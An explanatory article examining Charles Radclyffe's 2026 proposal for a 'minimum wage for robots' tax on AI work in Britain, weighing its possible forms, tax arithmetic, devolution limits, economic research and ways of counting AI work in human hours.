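# The "minimum wage for robots": Charles Radclyffe's proposal to tax AI

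## What Charles Radclyffe proposed in May 2026

The "minimum wage for robots" is a proposal for a new British tax on the use of artificial intelligence. Charles Radclyffe, who founded and runs the Cardiff software company EA Global AI, put it forward in early May 2026 in an interview with Huw Thomas of BBC Wales, *AI firms should face 'minimum wage for robots' to limit job cuts*. He is worried about office work. He thinks companies are adopting AI faster than governments can respond, and he wants ministers to be able to slow this down with a charge.

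The proposal is a kind of "robot tax", a tax on machines or software that do work people used to do. The best-known version came from Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, in 2017. Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. If a robot takes over the job, he argued, one would expect the state to "tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Economists objected at once, and Fortune (2026) recalled two of their replies when the debate resumed in August 2026. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University expected such a tax to lower growth by discouraging firms from investing in robots, and to reduce hiring where robots and people work side by side.

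Most of the "robots" in Radclyffe's proposal are software. The Indian broadcaster NDTV described his target as "robotic and digital AI employees", which includes both factory machines and AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task of several steps with little human direction. For example, an agent might open a questionnaire, look up the answers in a company's files, write a draft and send it to the right manager.

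The minimum wage in his slogan is the National Living Wage, the UK's legal minimum hourly pay for workers aged 21 and over. It has been £12.71 since April 2026 and will rise to £13.21 in April 2027. The government sets the rate on the advice of the Low Pay Commission, a body of employers, trade unionists and experts. Employers pay this wage to workers, and the state receives only the tax it collects. Part of that tax is National Insurance, a payroll tax. Employers pay 15% of each worker's earnings above £5,000 a year, and most workers pay 8% of what they earn above £12,570. A company that buys software pays no wage or National Insurance for the work the software does, so "minimum wage for robots" is a figure of speech.

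### What he told the BBC

Radclyffe said that every monthly bill his company, EA Global AI, sends for AI work represents "a job from the economy gone", with a data centre now doing the work. The journalist Nicole Kobie picked out the line in TechFinitive's *Yes, let’s tax the AI bots, but that isn’t enough*. Taken literally, the claim is probably too strong. His product fills in business questionnaires. If a customer employs someone who does nothing else, a month of the software may well replace a month of that person's work. But if someone spends a tenth of a 37.5-hour week on questionnaires and the software saves nine tenths of that time, they gain less than three and a half hours a week, which is much less than a whole job.

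He also said that AI can do in 20 seconds data entry that would take a person two weeks. Two weeks of full-time work is about 75 hours, so the AI would be about 13,500 times as fast. The speed gains in EA Global AI's own marketing are much smaller. According to TechRound's *EA Global AI Limited*, a profile of the firm, users report finishing sustainability questionnaires up to 90% faster and preparing answers to requests for proposals, the documents with which large buyers invite bids, in about a third of the usual time. I think the claims are compatible, because 20 seconds is how long the machine runs, while the 90% figure presumably also accounts for the time people spend checking and approving the draft. A 90% saving on a 75-hour job would still leave 7.5 hours of work.

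Radclyffe told the BBC that companies using AI were not currently making widespread job cuts but were noticeably recruiting less, NDTV reported. He said white-collar workers "in places like Cardiff" were at risk, and warned that some could be out of work "for the rest of their lives". He sells to these companies and was giving his own impression, without figures. The distinction between job cuts and reduced hiring matters for the design of a tax, because a charge on redundancies would miss jobs that firms never advertised.

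Then there is the remedy. A charge, he said, would let the government "throttle the adoption of AI and create a more level playing field". The reasoning seems to run as follows:

- AI work is very cheap next to human work, so companies are switching quickly.
- A charge would make it dearer, and some companies would switch later or not at all.
- The delay would give ministers time to see what was happening to jobs and to act.

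Every step here is open to dispute. The last one also assumes that ministers would use the time, although Radclyffe complains that they are slow. He also did not explain who the level playing field was for. The phrase most naturally refers to human workers and software, since employers pay wages and National Insurance only for the workers. But Radclyffe runs an AI company, and the phrase could equally refer to competition between AI companies that charge a lot and those that charge a little.

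Radclyffe did not give enough detail for an official to draft the tax, and he did not specify a rate. The slogan suggests £12.71 an hour, and some summaries say he would tax AI "at minimum-wage levels", but he did not go that far in the interview. He called the charge a "lever", which suggests a rate that ministers could raise or lower, and perhaps keep at zero until they needed it.

It is also unclear who would pay. In the BBC's headline, "AI firms" would face the charge, while NDTV understood him to want companies that use AI to replace human tasks to pay more. These are different taxpayers, often based in different countries.

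Radclyffe did not specify what unit the tax would apply to, which may be the hardest gap to fill. In TechFinitive, Kobie considered the obvious options and expected accountants to find a way around each. If the state taxed layoffs, companies would attribute them to business reasons. If it taxed the work bots completed, companies would under-report that work, and if it taxed spending on bots, they would record the spending under another heading. Finally, Radclyffe did not say what the money was for. It could fund retraining, benefits or general spending, and the choice may not have seemed important to someone who mainly wants to slow things down. The proposal could therefore mean at least three quite different charges, and the bill for the same work would vary enormously between them.

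### The June column: a price and a tax

On 25 June, about seven weeks after the interview, Radclyffe returned to the subject in *The UK Needs an AI Strategy Grounded in Reality* (Radclyffe, 2026), a guest column for the news site Business News Wales. He had spoken at London Tech Week, where he heard Keir Starmer, by then the outgoing Prime Minister, cite Warrington as a place that AI would help. Unilever's factory there employed between 3,000 and 5,000 people at its peak and about 120 when it closed in 2020, and developers now plan an AI data centre on the site. Radclyffe called the comparison "disingenuous". He wrote that a data centre needs some security guards and people to keep the power on, and will probably employ fewer people than the factory did in its last days. He expected south Wales and the north of England to lose administrative jobs, with little effect on London and the south-east.

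The column is more useful than the interview for understanding what Radclyffe wants, because in it he distinguishes between two things.

One part of the proposal is a price. Radclyffe wrote that, having been unemployed himself, he wanted to charge customers the minimum wage for each hour a person would have needed to do the work, however long the machine took. In his example from the BBC interview, the machine took 20 seconds to do what would have taken a person 75 hours. At £12.71 an hour, the customer would pay £953 instead of seven pence. The AI estimates the human hours, so the seller's own software determines the size of the bill. The customer pays the full amount to EA Global AI, and the state receives only the ordinary taxes on a company's sales and profits.

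The other is a tax. Radclyffe argued that AI companies, "no matter how we charge our customers", should pay tax in a different way, since a human doing the same job would have generated income tax and National Insurance. Gates proposed something close to this in 2017, but Radclyffe put it more harshly, describing AI companies as "taking money from government funds". That description seems to me wrong, or at least incomplete. No public money changes hands when a firm buys software. The Treasury loses revenue if the person who would have done the work ends up earning less, but not if they move to another job at the same pay.

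His aim also changed, though he did not remark on it. In May he wanted a charge that would slow AI down, but in June he wanted one that would "give back to the public purse". A tax can do some of both, but the more it discourages companies from using AI, the less there is to tax. A minister who wanted to hold back adoption would set a high rate and accept little revenue, while replacing lost income tax would depend on companies continuing to use AI and pay the charge.

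The hourly price is hard to find outside the column. SourceForge, a software directory, lists the firm's product, EasyAutofill, from $251.30 a month. G2, another directory, lists a free trial but no price in its *EasyAutofill Pricing Overview*. Neither mentions an hourly rate or the minimum wage. A starting price covers only the cheapest plan, and such listings go out of date, so large customers may well pay by the human hour under private contracts. But even counting each dollar as a pound, $251.30 buys fewer than 20 hours at the National Living Wage, about an eighth of a full-time month. If many customers pay bills of that size, not every monthly bill can represent a lost job.

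### The man and the firm

Radclyffe studied law at Cambridge but became an entrepreneur, according to his biography in London Tech Week's *Charles Radclyffe*. He has sold three technology businesses, held senior posts at the Royal Bank of Canada and Deutsche Bank, and was head of AI at the investment company Fidelity. He then co-founded EthicsGrade, an agency that rated companies for investors on how well they governed their use of AI. At the time, he wanted to address the harms of technology through disclosure. He told Grady (2023), in *5 Q’s with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, that the company wanted to "hold this mirror up to people" and let investors decide what they cared about. He also said he saw no sign that scandals and fines were deterring companies from using AI. That may be part of why he now proposes something stronger than a rating, though he has not said so.

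EA Global AI, which has its headquarters in Cardiff, says it was founded in 2020. Radclyffe likes to call it "the world's smallest global AI company", as he did in Business News Wales' *EA Global AI Appoints Remco Schut as Head of Strategic Accounts* (2026). Floww's promotional profile *EA seeks to drive enterprise efficiency with its form-filling AI platform* (2024) described it as running pilot programmes with 18 organisations that year. The company sells software for answering the long questionnaires that large companies send their suppliers about finances, security, carbon emissions and working conditions. Suppliers often answer these by copying from last year's spreadsheet. The software takes in the questionnaire as a Word, Excel or PDF file and searches the supplier's documents and previously approved answers for relevant material. An AI model then drafts a reply from what the search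 found, and the supplier's own experts are asked to approve it.

The firm describes its software to customers in terms that are hard to reconcile with its founder's BBC interview, in which he described it as removing a job from the economy every month. According to its TechRound profile, the firm has worked on "designing AI that enhances human expertise rather than attempting to replace it". The profile also calls the software a "collaborative colleague" and stresses that people keep control of the final text.

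Both descriptions could be accurate. When first drafts start to arrive in minutes, nobody has to lose a job right away. The team has more time, and when someone leaves, the manager has less reason to replace them. That would produce the pattern of few dismissals and less hiring that Radclyffe says he sees. But buyers hear only "enhances", which describes the effect at the time of sale, and not "gone", which describes the total effect over several years.

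Radclyffe also has a commercial interest in the policy. If EA Global AI does charge by the human hour, a competitor who charges a monthly subscription or bills by the token (the small unit of text that AI models read and write) can offer the same work for a fraction of the price. A law that forced every seller to charge at least the minimum wage would remove his firm's disadvantage. If the sellers kept the money, the law would also make the whole industry more profitable, including his firm.

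A tax would suit him less, because EA Global AI or its customers would have to pay it too, and any policy that did slow adoption would reduce his sales. The charge of self-interest therefore fits one version of the proposal much better than the others. Kobie made a related point in TechFinitive, suggesting that the largest technology companies like the idea of taxing bots because they still get paid while their customers cover the cost of the disruption.

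### The 2017 talk

Radclyffe was warning that machines would replace workers long before ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to suppose that he invented the concern to fit his price list. On 2 November 2017, he gave a TEDx talk called "Facing Your Fear: Three Steps To Surviving The Robot Revolution". According to Tech Wire Asia (2017), which reported the talk the next day, he said people should first accept that machines will do nearly all work that does not depend on the human touch, and that most of us will become unemployed. They should then rethink how an economy could support them, and look for a purpose in life other than a job.

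Even then he wanted governments to encourage automation in essential industries (power, water, food, transport and communication) and discourage it elsewhere. He reasoned that robots would make the necessities of life very cheap, so that people without jobs could still live decently. On farms, for example, robots could sow and tend mixed crops by older methods, with no labour cost and hardly any fertiliser. A few weeks later, in an interview with Tech Wire Asia (2017), he summed up the policy as "Hovis, not Foxconn", contrasting a British bread-maker with the Chinese manufacturer of iPhones. He had recently left Deutsche Bank's technology laboratory, and the interviewer drew on that experience to argue that large banks will gladly replace staff with technology to cut costs, leaving the state to support those people. The 2026 column makes the same argument. One news organisation had already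 dismissed him as a "techno communist", and he replied that time would tell.

Radclyffe's position, as well as his tone, changed between 2017 and 2026. In 2017 he considered the end of most jobs a goal worth pursuing, provided that society automated the right things first. In 2026 he describes unemployment as a calamity for those who lose their jobs, and his proposed charge does not distinguish necessities such as bread from other goods such as iPhones. That distinction would be awkward for him now, because the 2017 scheme would probably discourage EA Global AI's software, which completes tender documents and supplier questionnaires and is hard to count as a necessity.

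### The replies, and who could pass such a tax

The BBC published the interview alongside replies from the Treasury, a Welsh manufacturer and parties in the 7 May election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

The Treasury matters most because it would have to design the tax. Its public response to the economic effects of AI has so far been largely research. In June it helped launch the AI Economics Institute, which does not set policy, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026).

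The manufacturer was Oliver Conger, managing director of British Rototherm, a 170-year-old-plus engineering firm in Port Talbot. He is the sort of employer who might have to pay. In *Showing, Not Telling*, a column from December 2025, Conger (2025) described robots that carry materials across the factory floor, and "cobots", robots that work alongside people, in welding and assembly. The firm also has AI "employees" listed on its organisation chart. He wrote that they make mistakes and need training like any newcomer, but that he had never seen productivity rise so fast. His account of what happened to the workers is very different from Radclyffe's. Management sent a welder called Dan and his team to visit suppliers and choose the welding robot themselves, and they now program and maintain it.

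Rototherm illustrates two difficulties with a robot tax. First, its AI "employees" would be an unreliable basis for the tax, because the firm chose to put them on the chart and could remove them before a tax took effect. Second, the state would be taxing equipment that it had just helped the company to buy. According to Neath Port Talbot Council, the UK Shared Prosperity Fund supported Rototherm's investment in robotics and automation, partly to support local jobs. Rototherm is only one factory, run by an enthusiast, and welding in Port Talbot is very different from administration in Cardiff, so its experience cannot show how AI affects jobs in general.

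No party could have enacted the proposal by winning the Senedd election. Under the Government of Wales Act 2006, the UK Parliament controls most taxation, including corporation tax, VAT and National Insurance. It also controls the minimum wage. The Senedd controls taxes on property purchases and landfill, sets part of the income tax that people in Wales pay, and has power over local taxes such as council tax and business rates. In 2025 it used its local powers to let councils charge visitors for overnight stays. In theory, it might try to let councils tax AI in the same way, but a council would struggle to tax software that runs on a server in another country.

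Both Houses of Parliament and the Senedd have to approve a new tax for Wales, and the UK government has to be willing to start the process. Welsh ministers chose a tax on vacant land in 2018 to test this procedure, and years later they still did not have the power to introduce it.

Wales probably could not get round this by setting a legal minimum price instead of a tax. It has had a minimum price for alcohol since 2020, but the Welsh legislature passed that law on public health grounds, and it is hard to see a comparable basis for a minimum price on office software. Without London's agreement, a Welsh government that shared Radclyffe's worry could do little more than review its own grants and contracts and decide which kinds of automation to keep funding.

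## What the charge could be: a minimum price, a wage-sized tax or a replacement for lost taxes

A minimum wage moves money from an employer to a worker. A robot has no use for pay, so the money from a "minimum wage for robots" has to go to someone else, and the slogan doesn't specify who. If the company selling the AI keeps the money, the charge is a minimum price. If the state collects it, the charge is a tax, which could equal the full wage or only the tax a worker would have generated. For the two-week task in Radclyffe's BBC interview, the charge comes to about £953 if it equals the wage, or about £246 if it only replaces the lost tax.

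Each version needs a count of human-equivalent hours, meaning the hours a person would have needed for the work the AI did.

### Three readings of the slogan

A minimum price is the lowest price sellers may legally charge for AI work. The customer pays the seller's normal price or £12.71 for each human-equivalent hour, whichever is higher, and the seller keeps all of it. Of the three options, this is the closest in form to a real minimum wage, which sets a minimum price for labour. Radclyffe said in his June column that he wanted to bill his own customers this way. He did not ask Parliament to impose this on his competitors, so a legal requirement would go further than what he wrote. It might slow the adoption of AI by making it more expensive, but it would raise almost no money for the government.

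A wage-sized tax would add £12.71 to the seller's normal price for every human-equivalent hour, and the state would collect that amount. This is the most literal way to combine the tax and the minimum wage that Radclyffe asked for in May. Up to a point, it could serve both his wish to "throttle" AI and his later wish to raise money.

Radclyffe did not settle whether AI firms or their customers would pay. Oliver Conger of British Rototherm, whose factory would pay if the charge fell on users, told Thomas it was too early to put anything into policy and said, "Let's encourage the use of it."

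Whether the AI company or its customer has to pay the tax matters less than it might seem for who ends up poorer (the tax's "incidence"), because the company can raise its prices and the customer can bargain for a discount. It matters more for collection, because many AI companies are American and HMRC, the UK tax authority, can collect tax much more easily from a British customer than from an American seller. There is a precedent in VAT, which a British business usually accounts for itself when it buys software services from abroad.

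A replacement tax equals the income tax and National Insurance that a person doing the same work would have generated. In his June column, Radclyffe wanted AI companies to pay it to the state. It fits his aim of giving back to public funds, and it would slow adoption the least of the three options, because tax is only a fraction of a wage.

Mitha (2017), a former HMRC official, made a similar proposal nine years earlier. He suggested taxing firms on the "imputed notional income" of their robots, meaning income the law would treat the robots as having earned. He expected such taxes to make up for lost personal taxes and to slow automation. He also listed cruder options: a levy on what firms spend on robots, a higher rate of VAT on them, or an end to tax relief for buying them. None of these would require estimates of human hours, but all would need a legal definition of a robot, which Mitha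 urged the government to write.

### The bill for two weeks of data entry

Radclyffe told Thomas that some spreadsheet tasks had taken people up to two weeks, so the top of his range is 75 hours. At the National Living Wage, that comes to £953. It will rise to about £991 in April 2027, when all minimum wage rates go up by 3.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases But with Smaller Rises* (2026).

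A minimum price of £953 and a wage-sized tax of £953 lead to the same bill only if the software is almost free. If the seller would normally charge £100 for the job, the minimum price raises the bill to £953, while the tax raises it to £1,053. If the seller already charged £1,500, the minimum price would change nothing and the tax would still add £953.

The replacement tax takes more working out, because the tax on an hour's pay depends on what the worker earns in the whole year. Someone with 37.5 paid hours a week, or 1,950 a year, earns £24,784.50 at the National Living Wage. The state collects three taxes on that pay, at the rates in the government's payroll guidance, *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*:

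| Tax | Part of the pay it applies to | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | £12,214.50 (everything above £12,570) | 20% | £2,442.90 |
| Employee's National Insurance | £12,214.50 (everything above £12,570) | 8% | £977.16 |
| Employer's National Insurance | £19,784.50 (everything above £5,000) | 15% | £2,967.68 |
| Total | | | £6,387.74 |

Dividing the total by 1,950 gives £3.28 an hour, and 75 hours at that rate come to £246. (Scotland has its own income tax bands, and a worker there would pay about £40 a year less.)

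The replacement tax will also rise in April 2027, by a larger percentage than the wage. Most National Insurance thresholds stay frozen until April 2031, according to the payroll software company PayFit, so the whole pay rise falls above them. If the income tax allowance and the tax rates also stay the same, the replacement tax will be £3.49 an hour, or £262 for the task, an increase of 6.6% compared with 3.9% for the wage.

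The £246 also assumes a particular human. Under the 2026–27 rules, the same 75 hours could have generated quite different amounts of tax:

- £92 from a full-time worker aged 20 on the lower legal minimum of £10.85, because employers pay no National Insurance on under-21s at that level of pay.
- £132 at a very small firm, where the Employment Allowance, a £10,500 discount on the employer's annual National Insurance bill, can cancel the employer's share.
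- £410 from a full-time minimum-wage worker who keeps the job but loses 75 hours of it, because the lost pay all comes from above the thresholds, where the three taxes add up to 43%.
- £481 from someone who earns £20 an hour full-time.

A law would presumably set one standard hourly charge. But if the aim is to replace the tax the Treasury has lost, a charge based on the minimum wage would be too low for most experienced office staff and too high for a 20-year-old.

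With the seller's normal price again at £100, the three versions compare as follows:

| Charge | Who pays it | Who keeps it | Total cost of the task | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum price | The customer | The seller | £953 | Slowing adoption |
| Wage-sized tax | The AI firm or the customer | The state | £1,053 | Slowing adoption, with some revenue |
| Replacement tax | The AI firm | The state | £346 | Revenue |

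A minimum price would bring the Treasury little extra tax, because it would raise the seller's profit but lower the customer's. In this example the seller earns an extra £853, on which it owes £213 in corporation tax at the main rate of 25%. The customer's costs rise by the same £853, so it pays £213 less tax. If the seller pays its tax in another country, the Treasury loses the customer's £213 and collects nothing from the seller, so a minimum price on imported AI could reduce British tax revenue.

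### Does the tax system favour software?

Read as an argument about how the state taxes workers and software, Radclyffe's "level playing field" has three steps:

1. The state taxes the work that people do.
2. The state taxes the same work less when software does it.
3. Firms therefore have a reason to choose software even where a person would do the job as well for the same money.

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider set out an American version in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018). They argued that the United States raises most of its revenue from wages, so a firm can avoid tax by getting rid of employees. They wanted the law to be at least neutral between people and machines. They suggested, among other measures, denying firms the usual tax deduction for automated workers and giving tax breaks for human ones.

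An hour of work at the National Living Wage costs a typical British employer about £14.23, including National Insurance. The state collects £3.28 of that, or 23%, and the worker takes home the rest.

It is harder to say whether Britain taxes software less than workers. Corporation tax, at least, treats them alike, because a company deducts both wages and software subscriptions from its profits before working out the tax. Machines used to be at a disadvantage because firms had to spread the deduction over many years. Since 2023, full expensing has let companies deduct the whole cost of most new plant and machinery in the year they buy it, so a welding robot now gets much the same treatment as a welder's wages. In effect, the state covers a quarter of the robot's cost through the deduction and later takes a quarter of what it earns. A company therefore bears no corporation tax overall on a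 robot that only just earns back its cost, or on a welder who only just earns back their wages.

The bias towards AI comes from the taxes on pay, and VAT counteracts it for some employers. Businesses pay no VAT on wages but usually pay 20% on software. Most can reclaim it, but banks and insurers mostly cannot, because most of what they sell is exempt from VAT. For them, £100 of AI costs up to £120, while £100 of pay costs about £115 with employer's National Insurance, so the tax system may well slightly favour employing a person.

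The state collects much less tax per task when software does the work, mainly because the software is cheap. If a customer pays £100 for something that would have cost £1,067 in pay and employer's National Insurance, there is far less money to tax, whatever the rates. This is a good reason to worry about revenue, but it does not show that tax has distorted the firm's decision, since the firm would also choose the £100 option without taxes.

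Of the £1,067 that the employer saves by replacing this worker, about £114 is due to tax, in the form of employer's National Insurance. The other £953 is pay. The worker's own taxes, about £132, come out of that pay, but abolishing them would not let the employer pay less, because an adult must still receive the National Living Wage of £12.71 an hour. In better-paid jobs, employers may have to offer higher wages because of such taxes.

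A charge that did no more than cancel the bias would be about £114 for the task, less than half the replacement tax. A wage-sized tax goes far beyond neutrality, because it takes £12.71 from software for an hour on which a human worker generates £3.28. It would level the total cost instead. At a normal price of £100, the software would come to £1,053 and the person to £1,067. Radclyffe may have meant equal costs all along, but that is a different principle from equal taxes and needs its own defence, since equal costs would cancel the advantage of a cheaper way of working. (Whether such sums would change what firms do is a separate question.)

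#### The American estimates

The best-known attempt to measure the bias, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that taxes took 25.5% of what US employers spent on labour, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose when they find work. It put the effective tax rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of an asset sooner.

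These economists then built a model of how firms choose between workers and machines. Firms first automate the tasks at which machines have the greatest advantage, and stop at the task that a machine and a worker could do at the same cost. Automating a task close to that point barely raises productivity but still displaces a worker. If taxes have already made employment lower than it should be, that displacement does harm, and a small tax on automation can make society better off.

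With other taxes left as they were, the best automation tax in the model was 10.15%. It raised employment by 1.14% and reduced output by 0.1%. Correcting the underlying taxes worked better. Lowering the tax on labour to 18.22% and raising the tax on capital to 26.65% increased employment by 4.02% and removed any reason to tax automation.

The paper supports Radclyffe's premise much more than his remedy. In the model, a 10.15% tax prevents only automation that would cut the cost of a task by less than 10.15%. In Radclyffe's data entry example, the cost falls from £1,067 to £100, a cut of 91%, which is far too much for the tax to prevent. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their automation tax is not a uniform tax on robots, and that the best policy often subsidises machines in tasks where they have a strong advantage. Software that does two weeks of work in 20 seconds seems to be a candidate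 for that subsidy.

Lawrence Katz, one of two economists who commented on the paper in the same volume, doubted that a tax authority could tell which investments displace workers and which help them, and expected firms to relabel their equipment to escape the charge. He cited French evidence that automation had raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, where a firm that does not modernise may lose the work. He thought wage subsidies or training for workers at risk might be more practical.

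Eric Zwick objected mainly to the paper's assumptions about investors. The case for taxing capital more heavily than labour depends on savers and investors reacting little to the tax. The paper assumed that the supply of capital would rise by 0.65% for each 1% increase in the share of returns that investors keep. Zwick pointed to earlier estimates of between 6% and 14%, which would make taxes on capital far more damaging. He also noted that faster depreciation brings a deduction forward without making it larger, so it was worth little while interest rates were low. That point has weakened since 2020 because borrowing costs have risen, which makes an early deduction more valuable. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes government borrowing costs across the G7 as at or near their highest for decades.

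Zwick nevertheless regarded the fall in US taxes on capital as relatively uncontroversial. Some think tanks rejected more of the argument. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that promotes technological innovation, said a related MIT report was wrong about the relative taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that taxing equipment more would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, used the example of supermarket self-checkouts to object that the argument leaves out the useful things staff can do once they no longer have to run the tills. This objection is fair if the shop keeps its staff or they soon find other work, but much weaker otherwise.

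### Do AI firms take money from public funds?

A British government has good reason to worry about falling employment, because probably between a third and two-fifths of its revenue comes from taxes on work. Income tax and National Insurance together bring in a little over two-fifths, but some of the income tax falls on pensions, rents and savings.

People who disagree about robot taxes can share this concern. Robert Seamans opposed the idea in 2017 but said in the same comments, recalled by Fortune, that automation would require governments to rethink how they tax and spend. In Britain, McElroy reported in August in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) that an influential think tank considered tax reform essential as the population and the economy change. That summer, the political scientist Ben Ansell had written a discussion paper for the think tank IPPR, partly about how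 to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026), Ansell recalled that the newspapers had attacked a minor proposal about working pensioners and shown little interest in the part about AI.

Radclyffe's own version, that AI companies are "taking money from government funds", is a claim about who causes the loss and how large it is. The 75-hour task can be used to test it. Suppose the worker finds nothing else to do with those hours, so the Treasury loses the full £246. The employer saves £1,067 and spends £100 on software, so its profit rises by £967. Corporation tax at 25% on that profit is £242, so the Treasury recovers almost everything it lost, before counting any tax on dividends or on the software company's profits.

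This result depends on where the £967 goes. A small company paying the 19% rate would pay only £184 of it in tax, and a company with past losses to set against its profits might pay nothing for years. If competition forces the employer to cut its prices, the money goes to its customers, and the Treasury recovers only part of it through VAT and other taxes when those customers spend it. If a foreign AI company can charge nearly as much as the worker used to cost, most of the gain leaves the country.

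How much of the lost tax the Treasury recovers also depends on the worker's pay. For someone on £20 an hour, it loses £481 and recovers only about £399 in corporation tax, even if the employer keeps the whole saving as profit.

The government may also have to pay benefits to workers who lose their jobs. A replacement tax would not cover these, because Radclyffe defined it by the taxes a worker generates. According to a US estimate cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person out of work in the early and middle 2010s added about $4,900 a year to public spending. An unemployed person in Britain may claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, so the loss to public funds could be well above £3.28 an hour.

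The Treasury gains if the worker moves to an equally well-paid job, because it collects the £242 on top of the same £246. When a public employer such as a council uses AI for a task it used to pay a clerk to do, the council saves £967, and the Treasury loses at most £246 in tax plus whatever the clerk claims in benefits. Public funds therefore gain overall unless the clerk is out of work for a long time.

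Radclyffe's claim is therefore true only if many displaced people stay out of work or settle for lower pay, and the gains go mainly to foreign companies, untaxed profits or lower prices. Even then, "taking" is an odd word, because the employer decides whether to replace the worker and usually receives much of the saving.

The losses would have to be large to upset the national budget on their own. HM Treasury expects to meet the government's stability rule, one of its limits on borrowing, with £15 billion to spare in 2029–30. Each full-time minimum-wage job lost would reduce tax revenue by £6,388, so about 2.3 million would have to disappear to use up that margin. For jobs paying £20 an hour, the number is about 1.2 million. Benefits for people who lost their jobs would lower both figures, and taxes on higher profits would raise them.

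A minister who wanted only to recover the lost taxes could tax the profits of the companies that gained, without counting human hours. The October Budget taxed banks this way, raising the surcharge on their profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months to help pay for household energy support.

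## How to count an hour of work done by AI

A charge modelled on the minimum wage needs a number of hours, which nobody records for software, whereas a tax on profits can use figures that companies already calculate. Bill Gates's proposal has the same problem. In September 2026 he told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein that a government could "define a unit of labour" and tax it the same way whether a person or a machine supplied it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). That definition would largely determine who pays and how much.

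### Six possible units

At £12.71 an hour, the charge on Radclyffe's data entry task is 7 pence if the law counts the software's 20 seconds, and £953 if it counts the person's 75 hours, which are 13,500 times as long. A law could also use units that have nothing to do with time:

| Unit | What it counts | Who could measure it | Charge on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine running time | The time the computer spends on the task | The AI company or its data centre | 7 pence, at £12.71 an hour |
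| Human-equivalent hours | The time a person would have needed | Nobody directly, so someone has to estimate it | £953, at £12.71 an hour |
| Jobs removed | Posts that a firm cuts or leaves empty because of AI | The employer, who alone knows the reason | Nothing, unless a post goes |
| Tokens | The text that the model reads and writes | The AI company, which often bills by the token | 20 pence, if the task used 200,000 tokens and the tax were £1 per million |
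| Money spent on AI | The price on the invoice | The buyer and the seller | £10, if the price were £100 and the tax 10% |
| Physical robots owned | Machines on the premises | The owner or a visiting inspector | Nothing |

The rates for tokens and spending are only illustrations.

Machine time is the easiest unit to choose, but no single hourly rate would work because the ratio of human time to machine time varies too much between tasks. Collecting £953 for 20 seconds of machine time would require a rate of about £171,600 an hour. At that rate, the tax on an AI agent's work would be about £686,000 if it spent four hours on a job that takes a person eight, although a minimum-wage employee would do the same job for £102. The ratio also changes as chips improve, so the tax on the same work would fall whenever a data centre bought faster ones. It is also unclear what counts as one machine, because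 a data centre may split one customer's request across several chips while the same chips serve other customers.

Counting lost jobs comes closest to what worries Radclyffe. Employers report their workers' pay to HMRC every payday, so the tax authority can see that a payroll has shrunk, but not why. A new company that used AI instead of clerks from the start would owe nothing, while an older competitor that replaced its clerks would pay.

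Physical robots are the easiest to count. Thomas reported that British Rototherm has wheeled robots that carry trolleys around its factory. An inspector could count them in a morning, but the count would leave out the AI "employees" on Rototherm's organisation chart and everything that EA Global AI sells.

### When the AI estimates the hours

Radclyffe wants his firm's AI to estimate the human-equivalent hours that customers pay for. This does little harm as a way of pricing a private contract, because a customer who thinks 75 hours is too many can argue or buy from someone else.

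A legal minimum price would keep some of that protection, because the seller would want a long estimate and the customer a short one, so each would have a reason to check the other. Under a tax, both would want a short estimate. Cutting it from 75 hours to 37.5 would save them £477 between them, and only the Treasury, which would not have seen the work, would lose money. HMRC could require everyone to use a single approved estimating model, but companies would soon learn to describe their tasks in ways that lowered the estimate.

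The benchmark *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives some idea of how well such estimates work. It tracks the length of task that AI models can manage, using language models to estimate how long each task would take a person. That length doubled roughly every five months, fairly close to the seven months that researchers had found by timing people. This is encouraging, but if the language models had doubled every estimate, the growth rate would have been the same, while a tax based on those estimates would have been twice as high. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also leaves it unclear how much of one pattern in the results was real and how much came from the estimates.

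Counting AI's work in human hours also requires deciding whose speed to use as the standard. British minimum wage law already has a method for people who are paid by the piece. The employer tests typical workers and divides their average hourly output by 1.2, so that slower workers can still earn the minimum wage. If typical clerks complete 10 forms an hour, the legal standard is 8.33 forms an hour, and the employer must pay at least £1.53 per form. By the same method, a form completed by AI would count as 7.2 minutes of human work.

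This would suit repetitive office tasks quite well, as long as some people still did them by hand. Once nobody did, the last test would become outdated as the forms and the tools available to a person changed. A clerk filling in questionnaires in 2030 would presumably use AI. If that clerk needed two hours, the charge for the same task would be £25. Keeping the 75 hours would mean taxing firms for the time a person would have needed before AI, and legislators would have to decide for how many years.

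### What METR found when it timed people

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how long tasks take people so that it can express a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that the model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR timed the tasks. For the longer ones, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most of them worked in the same computer environment as the AI. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed.

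The researchers then took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow people than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. They used 2,529 hours of human attempts to cover 148 tasks, or about 17 hours per task, and still had to estimate the lengths of another 21. HMRC would have to do this for office work in every industry, and repeat it as the work changed.

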